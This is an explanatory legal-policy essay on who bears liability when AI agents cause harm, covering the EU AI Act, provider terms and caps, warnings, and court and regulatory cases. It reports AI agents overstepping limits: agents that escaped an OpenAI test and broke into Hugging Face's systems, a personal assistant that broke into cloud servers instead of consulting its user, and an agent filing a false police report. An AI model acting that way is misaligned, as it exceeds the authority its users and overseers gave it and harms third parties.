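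One new rule shows that legislators can divide duties by control without using the high-risk category. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A builder breaks the ban if it designs a system for this purpose, or if the system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and the builder has not taken reasonable precautions. A builder that controls its system through a website may have to follow up reports of misuse, while regulators take account of what a builder can feasibly do after an open-source release. A deployer breaks the ban only by deliberately using a system to make such material.

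Private users are not deployers, so the man whose agent removed another customer from a gym's waiting list would have had no deployer's duties under the Act, even if he had lived in the EU. The amended Act, as published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), also exempts open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk or come under the prohibitions or transparency rules.

For the refund agent, the Act thus leaves most of the division between the software firm and the shop to their contract.

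## Can a contract or disclaimer move a duty to someone else?

A small shop rarely writes that contract. It accepts the software firm's standard terms, and the software firm has already accepted the model developer's. Firms can usually use such terms to agree on which of them pays for a loss. They can also hand over a task, such as watching the agent, but only to someone who is able to do it, and the original holder often remains legally responsible as well. They can't cancel a duty they owe to someone outside the contract, such as the courier, because he hasn't agreed to the terms.

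Many terms for agents blur these differences by making the customer "solely responsible" for whatever the agent does.

### What sellers put in their terms

In October 2026, SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) announced that its agent Grok Bot could make phone calls. *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Hembree, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the agent spent about 25 minutes negotiating a man's internet bill, which he said saved him nearly $500 a year. Hembree warned that users may have to answer for everything the agent says.

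Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, published by an affiliate of SpaceXSI, make the customer the "caller of record", solely responsible for calls, and require the customer to indemnify the provider if somebody sues over one. The customer is also responsible for the agent's actions in general, "whether or not such actions were intended, anticipated, or authorized". The main exception is for losses that the provider directly caused through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so the customer bears losses from the provider's ordinary carelessness.

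Moving a duty to the user is easiest to defend for phone calls. According to EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users*, the user approves each call, follows a live transcript and can hang up at any time. She can't take back a sentence the agent has already spoken, but she has more control than most users of agents.

Moving the duty to the customer by contract is harder to defend for work the agent does alone. The customer must monitor "recurring or unattended activities" and use appropriate human review before payments, deletions and legal commitments. The provider says its approval controls are only aids and accepts no liability for anything they fail to prevent. Since the testers in Anthropic's experiment let most dangerous commands through, a seller should expect this kind of review to fail often.

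OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are shorter and milder in tone. They make users responsible for what their agents do, for oversight that suits the task, and for any purchases. Users must also promptly report payment errors to their bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates these rules to 30 September 2026.

Clauses that make users responsible for an agent's actions are recent. A June 2025 version of xAI's *Terms of Service* made users responsible for what they typed and for the text or images they got back. The current version adds the agent's actions. These are quite different from text, because a user can read a draft before sending it, but an agent may finish an action before the user knows about it.

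Banks have begun to write terms for their customers' own AI agents. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* make anyone who uses an AI agent on the bank's systems responsible for "any actions or errors" that result when the agent misreads instructions or exceeds its authority. The clause does not mention losses, and another clause preserves the bank's legal obligations to its clients, so the wording does not require customers to bear every loss.

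One of those obligations comes from an American federal law that limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers and voids any agreement to waive that protection. The law may not help much with agents, because it generally doesn't cover transfers by someone the customer gave access to her account. It is unsettled whether an agent that exceeds its instructions counts as such a person. Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan's head of merchant services, said it was unclear who must fix an agent's mistaken purchase, according to TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*.

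### Caps and indemnities

Terms also limit how much a seller has to pay. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers set the limit at the greater of $100 and what the user has paid. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses set it at twelve months' fees. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* has a similar limit, which also appears in a more recent machine-written summary, ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

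| Terms | Most the seller normally pays | Claims the seller covers | Claims the customer covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXSI, consumers | Amount paid or $100, whichever is greater | None | Any that arise from using the service |
| SpaceXSI, businesses | 12 months' fees | Infringement of intellectual property | Any about products the customer builds on the service |
| OpenAI, businesses (older version) | 12 months' payments | Infringement of intellectual property | Any about the customer's applications |

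Even the cover for intellectual property claims is narrow. SpaceXSI excludes claims arising from products that its customers build, and OpenAI withdraws its cover if the customer ignored or switched off relevant safety features. If the software firm had built the refund agent on SpaceXSI's model, it could expect no help with the courier's claim. If the courier sued SpaceXSI, the firm might also have to pay SpaceXSI's legal costs, and the twelve-month cap does not apply to those costs.

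Texas law, which governs SpaceXSI's business contracts, limits this somewhat. Texas courts make one party pay for the other's negligence only if the contract says so expressly and conspicuously. A general promise to cover all claims about a product might therefore not protect a developer whose careless training caused the harm.

Many other platforms also have clauses that make users responsible. In *User Solely Responsible For App Actions*, ConductAtlas counts 282 of 352 platforms (80%) as having a clause of the same type as OpenAI's rule on connected apps. This count is a rough guide at best, because ConductAtlas is a commercial tracker that uses a model to read at least some of the documents, and a clause about apps may concern much simpler software than an agent.

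### How the terms stack up

Each party in a value chain can pass on the risk it has accepted. SpaceXSI requires its business customers to have terms with their own users that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as its own terms do. An addendum from Twilio, which sells communications software to other businesses, makes Twilio's customers solely responsible for reviewing AI output before they rely on it. Hobbyists can bear the same responsibility as a software firm, because SpaceXSI's *Third-party bot terms* make anyone who builds and shares a bot solely responsible for any actions it performs.

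This example uses invented figures to show how liability caps work in a chain of contracts. Suppose a careless model update makes the refund agent pay fraudulent claims at 200 shops, and each shop loses £60,000, for a total of £12 million. Each shop pays the software firm £6,000 a year, and the software firm pays the developer £200,000 a year. Each contract caps liability at twelve months' fees.

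The shops can each recover £6,000 from the software firm, for a total of £1.2 million. The software firm can recover £200,000 of that from the developer.

| Party | Loss it bears | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 200 shops | £10.8 million | 90% |
| Software firm | £1.0 million | 8.3% |
| Model developer | £0.2 million | 1.7% |

The developer made the mistake but bears less than 2% of the loss. Apart from the risk of losing customers, it has little financial reason to spend £1 million on tests that would have saved the shops £12 million. If the software firm's terms also exclude all liability for the agent's actions, the shops bear the whole loss.

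A small deployer, such as a shop, often has to accept responsibility under developer's terms that it could not negotiate. It can't pass much of that responsibility on to its customers, because consumer law gives them rights that a contract can't exclude.

A large deployer can push duties towards both its suppliers and its users, which a two-person shop cannot do, so the risk moves towards whoever has the least power to refuse it. In a February 2026 letter, *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws* (2026), JPMorgan Chase told its AI suppliers to make sure their systems met key legal requirements, because the bank relies on them to meet its own. The bank also requires any firm that accesses other people's accounts through its website to indemnify it, and treats the access itself as agreement.

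### Who pays and who does the work

Payment is the easiest thing for firms to move. If the software firm promises to reimburse the shop for wrong refunds, the shop pays its customers and then claims the money back. Nobody outside the two firms is worse off, as long as the shop can afford to pay first. If the software firm goes bankrupt before it reimburses the shop, the shop bears the loss.

Moving a task is harder, because an agreement does not give the party taking it on the skill, information or controls it requires. SpaceXSI's business customers can choose to have the company keep none of their data, but they must then keep any records themselves. This transfer is reasonable because the customers asked for it and can save the data as it passes through their own systems.

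Suppose a clause makes the shop responsible for watching the refund agent at night, but the shop has no off switch and nobody awake. The shop may have promised to pay for what happens at night, but nobody is watching the agent. If the software firm knew this when it wrote the clause, it should still have to watch the agent or switch it off until morning.

Burgess gives the terms more weight. He admits that people often accept them "with only half a thought", but holds that their agreement still makes them responsible for safe use, leaving the provider responsible only for serious bugs. A user is bound by some of the rules she accepts without reading. But Burgess also says that nobody can promise for another, so she can promise to check what the agent does, but not that a model she did not train will obey the law. Terms that make her solely responsible for ensuring that every action is lawful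 in effect make her liable for any unlawful ones.

English law also treats some duties as non-delegable, which means the holder may hire someone competent to perform the duty but remains liable if that person is careless. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the council responsible for the school owed her such a duty, so it would be liable for carelessness by the people running the lesson even if it had not been careless itself. The court gave weight to her dependence on the school and her lack of control over how it arranged the lesson.

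English courts apply this idea to a limited range of cases, mostly involving unusually dangerous work or people in someone's care. The kettle customer probably couldn't rely on it, but she doesn't need to, because she has her own claim against the shop.

Duties under a regulatory statute work similarly. An employer can pay the builder of a hiring agent to monitor it, but the authorities can still pursue the employer if it neglects its duties as a deployer. The written agreements that the EU AI Act requires between providers and their suppliers settle who helps whom, but the provider still answers to the regulator.

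### People who never agreed

The courier has not accepted anyone's terms. Ordinarily, only the parties to a contract can enforce it or be bound by it. IMDA lists this doctrine, called privity, as a limit on what contracts can do. If the refund agent falsely accuses the courier, the shop can't defend itself by pointing to the software firm's disclaimer.

Consent likewise can waive only a person's own rights, so nothing Alice agreed to could have waived the claims of the people whose documents her assistant exposed.

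*xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that SpaceXSI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued a man it accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, while other people were suing the company on the view that it was responsible. A British lawmaker later brought a claim over fake images of her, and the company denies liability, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). Grok's terms may help the company recover money from a user who broke them, but a person does not agree to those terms by appearing in an image someone else made.

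A contract can still affect outsiders indirectly. IMDA's group notes that when Singapore courts decide whether one party owed another a duty of care, and how far that duty went, they may consider the surrounding contracts and the parties' bargaining positions. Suppose the shop accepted a low cap on the software firm's liability in exchange for a discount. A court might hesitate to let the shop escape the cap by suing the firm for negligence. The courier received no discount, so that reasoning should not count against him.

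The parties can also choose to give outsiders rights. British law lets a contract name people who may enforce it, so the shop and the software firm could promise every courier a human review of any complaint about him. SpaceXSI's business terms instead use this kind of power to let the company's affiliates rely on its liability limits, and they give almost no one else outside the contract any rights.

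A notice can warn outsiders, but it does not by itself shift losses to them. Grok Bot must identify itself as a virtual assistant on its calls, which lets the person who answers hang up or be more careful. Someone who stays on the line has not thereby agreed to bear the loss if the agent lies to her.

### Terms that courts may refuse to enforce

A term does not always bind even the people who agreed to it. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. EU law has a similar test for terms that the parties did not individually negotiate. The UK Act also stops a shop from excluding its liability for faulty goods. If a shop posted a notice that its agent's refund decisions are final, a customer who bought a faulty kettle would still have her rights under the Act.

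Business customers get less protection than consumers. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, no business can exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. Many other limits in its standard terms are valid only if they are reasonable. When a contract limits liability to a fixed sum, the court considers whether the seller had the resources to meet a larger claim and could have insured against it. Both factors could count against a rich developer that caps its liability at a small customer's annual fees.

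A shop that accepts a contract under Texas law may lose this protection, unless the main purpose of choosing that law was to avoid the Act. American courts can reject a term as unconscionable, but they usually enforce liability caps between businesses.

Consumer law already changes how much liability SpaceXSI accepts. In a separate clause for European consumers, the company accepts responsibility for losses that it caused by breaching its terms or that were reasonably foreseeable when the user signed up. An American whose agent buys the wrong $2,000 laptop may face a cap of $100 or the fees he has paid, while a user in Dublin with the same product and the same control over it can argue that the whole loss was foreseeable.

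Sellers sometimes promise more in public than their terms allow. RedUSERS's *Elon Musk da garantías sobre Grok que SpaceX no considera* (2026) reports Elon Musk's assurance that the company would cover an agent's mistaken purchase, although its policy put responsibility on the user. The company's terms dated twelve days after that report exclude statements its employees or representatives make to users. In Britain, however, what a business tells a consumer about its service can become part of the contract if the consumer took it into account when signing up. That seems fair, because a company that uses a promise to attract customers should not be able to cancel it in terms that few of them read. The European Commission's draft guidelines are similarly strict with builders whose marketing contradicts the exclusions in their terms.

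An unenforceable term can still deter people from suing, because they believe it. SpaceXSI's consumer terms add that some of the limits may not apply in some places, but leave users to find out which limits and where. American users also agree, where the law permits, not to join a class action and to bring most disputes in two Texas counties. If a fault costs 10,000 people $300 each, the total is $3 million, but hardly anyone would travel to Texas over $300. Rules on where and how people may sue can therefore protect a seller as much as a liability cap does.

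### Why let firms divide the risk at all?

Contracts can still be a good way to divide risk between firms. IMDA's group agreed that they are an effective and efficient way to define each party's responsibilities at every stage and to settle in advance who bears a loss. They can also cover details that no statute could specify, such as who should monitor a particular refund agent overnight, or how large a refund needs approval in a shop whose prices vary widely.

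Caps also have a good economic justification. A developer that charges £1,000 a year can't know whether a customer will use the model to sort emails or to approve £10 million loans. If it were liable for every resulting loss, it would have to charge the email customer for the lender's risk. The lender knows what is at stake, so it can limit the agent, buy insurance or negotiate a higher cap for a higher price. SpaceXSI's business terms state that its prices reflect how the terms allocate risk.

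This argument depends on the buyer knowing what risk it is accepting. Suppose a shop gets a £500 discount for bearing all losses from an agent. The agent makes 600 decisions a day, or 219,000 a year, and each wrong decision costs £20. If it gets one decision in 10,000 wrong, the expected loss is about £440 a year and the discount is a fair deal. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, the expected loss is about £4,400. Both agents could come with the same warning that mistakes are possible, so the warning wouldn't help the shop judge whether the discount is fair.

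Competition may not correct this. A shop that can't tell the two agents apart will buy the cheaper one, so a seller gains little by offering to bear more of the risk. Even if the shop is well informed, the price it agrees to won't include the courier's losses unless the law makes one of the firms pay for them.

A court could reasonably enforce a liability cap between two firms if the buyer had a real choice and the seller disclosed the failures it knew about. A seller that hid an error rate it had measured has a much weaker case for enforcing the cap, because the buyer did not knowingly agree to that risk.

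### When a warning is enough

Most terms contain warnings as well as limits. SpaceXSI warns that its agents' actions may contain "hallucinations" or be unsuitable for the user's purpose. Twilio warns that its AI output may be inaccurate or offensive, or even pose "a threat to public safety". These warnings are true, but they would be just as true of an agent that fails once a week as of one that fails once a minute, so users can act on them only by checking everything or avoiding the product.

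Other warnings identify a danger but not how likely it is. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* quotes a warning from the software company Predictive Index that its AI may show somebody else what a user types. In response, a careful customer can keep personal details out of her requests.

The refund agent example shows what a measured failure rate adds. As before, the agent makes 600 decisions a day and gets six wrong because it misreads dates on some of the 200 scanned receipts. The employee has time to check 30 decisions. Suppose five of the six mistakes involve faded receipts, and the shop gets about twenty faded receipts a day.

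| Warning the shop receives | What the employee checks | Mistakes she can expect to find per day |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent may act unexpectedly" | 30 of all 600 decisions | 0.3 |
| "It misreads the date on 3% of scanned receipts" | 30 of the 200 decisions with scans | 0.9 |
| "Most misread dates are on faded receipts" | All 20 decisions with faded receipts | 5 |

She finds more than sixteen times as many mistakes with the most specific warning as with the vaguest one, and she takes 80 minutes instead of two hours. It is now fair to say that the shop has a duty to check faded receipts, because before the warning it could not have known that checking them was the most useful thing to do.

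A warning meant to discharge a duty to inform should state what the failure is, how often and under what conditions it happens, and which version the seller tested. It has to reach someone who can act on it in time. A failure rate in a technical document that only the software firm receives does not warn the shop.

A contract can keep a warning from reaching the people who need it. SpaceXSI's business terms treat performance information about its services as confidential, so a software firm that learned a failure rate from SpaceXSI might need written permission to tell the shop. A model developer that warns its customer but forbids the customer to pass the warning on should not be able to rely on having warned people.

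Even a good warning doesn't always discharge a duty to fix the problem. Suppose checking faded receipts costs each of 200 shops £20 a day in wages, or £1.46 million a year in total. If the developer could fix the fault for £300,000, relying on a warning would be very expensive by comparison. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law, likewise holds that, for products generally, a warning does not replace a reasonably safe design. But if fixing the fault would cost £20 million, or nobody knew how to fix it, a specific warning might be all that the developer could fairly owe the shops.

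Sellers have a reason to prefer vague warnings, because a precise one proves that they knew about the fault. But a vague warning can also count against them. SpaceXSI would struggle to persuade a court in Dublin that a mistaken purchase was unforeseeable if it had warned every user that its agent may hallucinate. Courts could give sellers more reason to be precise by counting a warning in their favour only for the dangers it described well enough for the buyer to act on.

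Some failures are too new for anyone to have measured. For these, the most honest warning available is "The agent may act unexpectedly", which gives the shop a good reason to keep the agent's permissions narrow. The warning does not help the courier, who never received it and could not have acted on it.

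## What have courts and national regulators decided so far?

So far, courts have ruled mostly on chatbots, search summaries and screening software, rather than on agents that make payments or file complaints. The cases also carry different weight. A final judgment settles who owes what. When an American judge refuses to dismiss a claim, she decides only that the law might allow it if the alleged facts are true. A complaint that no judge has considered is one side's account.

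### Companies held to what their systems said

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, published on another page of the website, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

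Air Canada barely explained its argument, which the tribunal summed up as a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes those words as the airline's own. The tribunal called the argument remarkable and treated the chatbot as part of the website. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

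The decision is final, but it does not bind other courts. The tribunal did not need to ask who had built the chatbot because Moffatt's claim, like the kettle customer's, was against the company whose website he had used.

The German case concerned people who had never used the system. Google's AI search summaries had falsely described two publishing companies as running subscription scams under changing names. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating the claims. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google could not use the legal protection that covers search engines and companies that host other people's material (LG München I, 2026).

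PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons. The summaries were worded differently from their sources and made claims that appeared in none of them. Treating them as ordinary search results would also have left the victims without a remedy, since there was no other author to sue. Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves, but that defence is weak when a publisher's customers believe the summary and stay away.

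The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. Vetrugno (2026) points out in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that it is an interim injunction, which stops the statements for now and awards no damages. According to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, Google must pay 80% of the legal costs and said it would appeal. German courts usually divide costs according to how much each side wins, so the publishers probably did not get everything they asked for. Because Google both developed the AI and ran the search service, the ruling leaves open who would be liable if a shop's website displayed a false summary written by another company's model.

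An American court reached a different result a year earlier. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes and the journalist had not believed the claim. She also found no negligence and no damage to Walters. Warnings helped OpenAI where a similar defence failed Google, but a false claim shown to one sceptical reader also does much less harm than one on a public search page. A Canadian musician, Ashley MacIsaac, is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely called him a sex offender.

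### Can a claim reach the supplier?

Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

Workday replied that it was not the employer. But American discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents, in the legal sense of people or firms that act on its behalf. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that in July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the claim in *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed on that basis. Workday could be liable for how it rejected applicants if employers had given it that job, as Mobley alleged. The judge distinguished this from supplying a simple tool such as a spreadsheet. She rejected Mobley's separate argument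 that Workday was an employment agency.

In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. She did not decide in either order whether the software discriminated. But the orders suggest that when an employer delegates a decision to a supplier, a rejected applicant can sue both the supplier and the employer.

The reasoning in Mobley may not extend to companies much further up the supply chain. Workday resembles the system builder, and employers had deliberately delegated a task to it. If its software had run on another company's language model, the employers might never have heard of that company, let alone delegated anything to it. Mobley's theory also depends on the wording of discrimination laws, so the courier who lost work because of a false complaint could not simply rely on it.

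*Garcia v. Character Technologies* involved defendants further up the development chain. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI. She sued the company, its founders and Google, where the founders had worked on similar technology before starting the company.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, rather than claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as speech protected by the US Constitution.

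Google argued that it had not made or run the app, but the judge allowed a claim against it as the maker of a component. Under American law, a company that supplies a component is usually liable for a defective product only if the component itself is defective, or if the company took a substantial part in building it into the product and this caused the defect. Garcia alleged that Google had helped integrate its models into the app. The judge also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies' wrongdoing.

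In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The case therefore produced no finding that either company was liable, and no appeal court examined the judge's reasoning.

Under the component rule, a developer's liability would depend on how it sells its model. If it sends engineers to help the software firm build the refund agent, it may take on liability that it would avoid by selling access through a website and asking no questions. That could discourage help that makes agents safer. A court could reduce this problem by looking at what the engineers did and counting careful help in the developer's favour. The court would also have to decide when a model is itself defective. A tendency to misread dates might not count as a defect, because no general-purpose model is free of errors.

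### California against OpenAI

The most important pending case concerns the agents that escaped an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* in San Francisco Superior Court. The case is at its earliest stage, and the court has not ruled on any of the allegations.

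The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* denies that the models went rogue. It says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

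California makes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. This claim holds a company to its own promises, and a broken promise is easier to prove than a breach of a general duty to make models safe. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. A developer that had said nothing about its testing would be harder to accuse of deception, even if its tests were just as dangerous.

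The second claim, public nuisance, avoids that weakness because California needs no contract with OpenAI to bring it. A public nuisance is an interference with a right shared by a community or a large number of people, and a court can order whoever causes one to end it. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld such an order against former makers of lead paint, who had promoted it for homes while knowing the danger. OpenAI can reply that a break-in at one company harms that company, not the public. California anticipates this reply in its complaint by listing other targets, including foreign government databases with health information, and by arguing that almost any service connected to the internet is at risk.

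The state wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, repayment of money wrongly obtained, any profits from the violations, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to only $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted each person OpenAI misled. The orders probably matter more than the penalties, since they could set out what a developer must do before it tests a dangerous model.

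*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. If every laboratory has the problem, that is a reason to regulate them all, but it does not show that OpenAI took enough care.

Four advocacy groups are trying to establish that kind of wider duty by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites, among other incidents, a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property because of the violation. This is an obstacle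 for the groups because the incidents mostly happened to other people.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over ChatGPT. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state's claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. These claims would test a developer's duties more directly than a claim about misleading statements. But OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, and it also ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Even if both states won, a court would still have to decide what a developer owes when another firm builds and runs the agent.

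### Laws that name both developers and deployers

Air Canada's argument would fail in California without a judge having to consider it, because AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy.

The law does not make anyone liable, however. A defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was more at fault. A Californian shop that used the refund agent could not blame the agent for a false complaint, but it could blame the software firm's instructions or the developer's training. The courier would still have to prove the rest of his case.

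Colorado tried to specify the duties in its 2024 AI law, SB 24-205. The law covered systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers and deployers each had to take reasonable care to protect people from unlawful discrimination.

| Duties in Colorado's 2024 text | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Describe the system's uses, known risks, data and testing | Set up a risk management programme and assess the system's impact |
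| During use | Keep the public summary of its systems up to date | Review each system every year; tell people that it is helping to decide about them |
| When something goes wrong | Warn the attorney general and known deployers of discrimination risks within 90 days | Report discrimination to the attorney general; give the person reasons, a chance to correct data and an appeal |

This division largely follows what developers and deployers can each see and control. Only Colorado's attorney general could enforce the 2024 law, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, and proposals for a narrower replacement followed. The 2024 text is therefore a better guide to how legislators might divide the work than to what firms in Colorado must do today.

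### Britain looks beyond the deployer

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treats a business as responsible for its agent's dealings with customers, even if another company supplied the agent. That approach is harder to apply to a personal assistant such as Alice's, because there is no business between her and the company that sells it.

On 30 October 2026 four regulators jointly addressed such agents: the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator ICO, and the communications regulator Ofcom. The DRCF, the forum through which they cooperate, explains in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) how existing law applies to personal agents. The regulators created no new duties. In November they sent ministers a letter that, according to DRCF (2026), sets out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. Those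 firms are system builders and, in many cases, model developers.

Later that month, the FCA went further in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that technology companies could come under financial regulation as their agents begin to arrange loans, make payments easier or take investment decisions for consumers.

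In Britain it is a crime to carry on a regulated financial activity without authorisation or an exemption. A company whose assistant moves a user's savings might therefore need permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) before selling the assistant, and would then have to meet the FCA's standards even if no one had lost money. This requirement could matter more than a court ruling on one agent's mistake. It would depend on what the agent does, so a company could not avoid it by calling itself a technology supplier. It would probably not apply to a developer whose model a bank uses inside its own product, because the bank provides the service.

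### Who gave the instruction?

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said at a Reuters conference on 25 September 2026 that he would resist describing agents as actors with wills of their own. He argued that people don't treat a tool as the problem when it has only carried out its user's instructions. His remarks have no legal force.

Commentators disagreed about whom the FTC chair meant. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) presents his remarks as directed at businesses that use agents. In *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, Hennis (2026) notes that Reuters took the remarks to be about developers, but thinks the logic applies to whoever gave the instruction.

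Ferguson's record fits Hennis's reading. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, recalls that in 2024 Ferguson opposed the FTC's action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He objected to penalising a developer for other people's possible misuse of a tool with many purposes. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in 2025. Ferguson's recent remarks are consistent with his earlier position if responsibility depends on who gave the instruction, since Rytr's users would have asked for the fake reviews, while OpenAI itself gave its agents the task that ended at Hugging Face.

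But whether someone gave an instruction is a poor test of responsibility when an agent goes beyond what anyone asked. Alice told her assistant to book a class and to consult her before doing anything serious. Instead, it broke into a cloud company's servers. Ferguson said that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, audit trails later showed that the systems were following instructions. That may be true of the goal, but Alice's assistant chose the means, and a rule based only on the goal would make her responsible for a break-in she had tried to prevent. It makes more sense to ask who could have limited the means.

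Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails is more useful. Zweifel-Keegan thinks it in effect creates a federal standard that requires companies to log who authorised each task, and with what permissions and limits. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a speech, but a deployer without such a log would struggle to show that it had set sensible limits. The FTC has also reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI models, so the agency's view of developers' duties may soon become clearer.

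### Washington's reliance on lawsuits

The White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate failure to take responsibility.

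Lawsuits can encourage care only if plaintiffs can win them. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with agents. If an agent breaks into a server while the agent's owner is asleep, neither the owner nor the developer intended the break-in. Stanciuc also reports a warning from another law professor, Gabriel Weil, that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable.

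That claim holds better for criminal law than for civil law. Negligence does not require an intention to break in, only a failure to take reasonable care owed to the victim. The hard part is establishing that the developer owed such care to a company it had never dealt with.

Two proposals in Congress address developers' liability, but neither is law. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Both proposals suggest that their sponsors don't expect courts to hold developers liable reliably under present law, although Bessent hopes they will.

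### Where model developers stand

| Case | Role of the party sued | Result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Deployer | Airline pays | Final |
| Publishers against Google, Munich | Developer and deployer in one | Google must stop repeating the claims | Interim; Google said it would appeal |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Developer selling its own chatbot | OpenAI won | Decided without a trial |
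| *Mobley v. Workday* | System builder | Claim may proceed | No finding on discrimination |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | System builder, and Google as alleged component maker | Most claims could proceed | Settled before trial |
| *People v. OpenAI Foundation* | Developer running its own agents | None | Pending |

Existing law can be applied to deployers with little difficulty. The tribunal in Moffatt's case needed only the ordinary rules on careless statements, the same ones it would have applied to a badly informed employee. The evidence is thin, since the table contains only one final ruling against a company for what its AI system did, and that was a small-claims decision. But the regulators' statements support the same conclusion, and nobody has proposed a convincing reason why replacing a clerk with software should reduce a shop's duties to its customers.

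Most of the upstream cases concern a company that also ran the system or sold it to the public, so they are weak evidence against this pattern. Google published the summaries, and OpenAI ran the test. Workday allegedly did part of the employers' job, though it did not make the final hiring decisions. The only claim in the table against a company purely as a supplier of technology is Garcia's claim against Google, and it survived because she alleged that Google was involved much more closely than an ordinary seller would be. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds that the remaining gaps in liability are largest for model developers.

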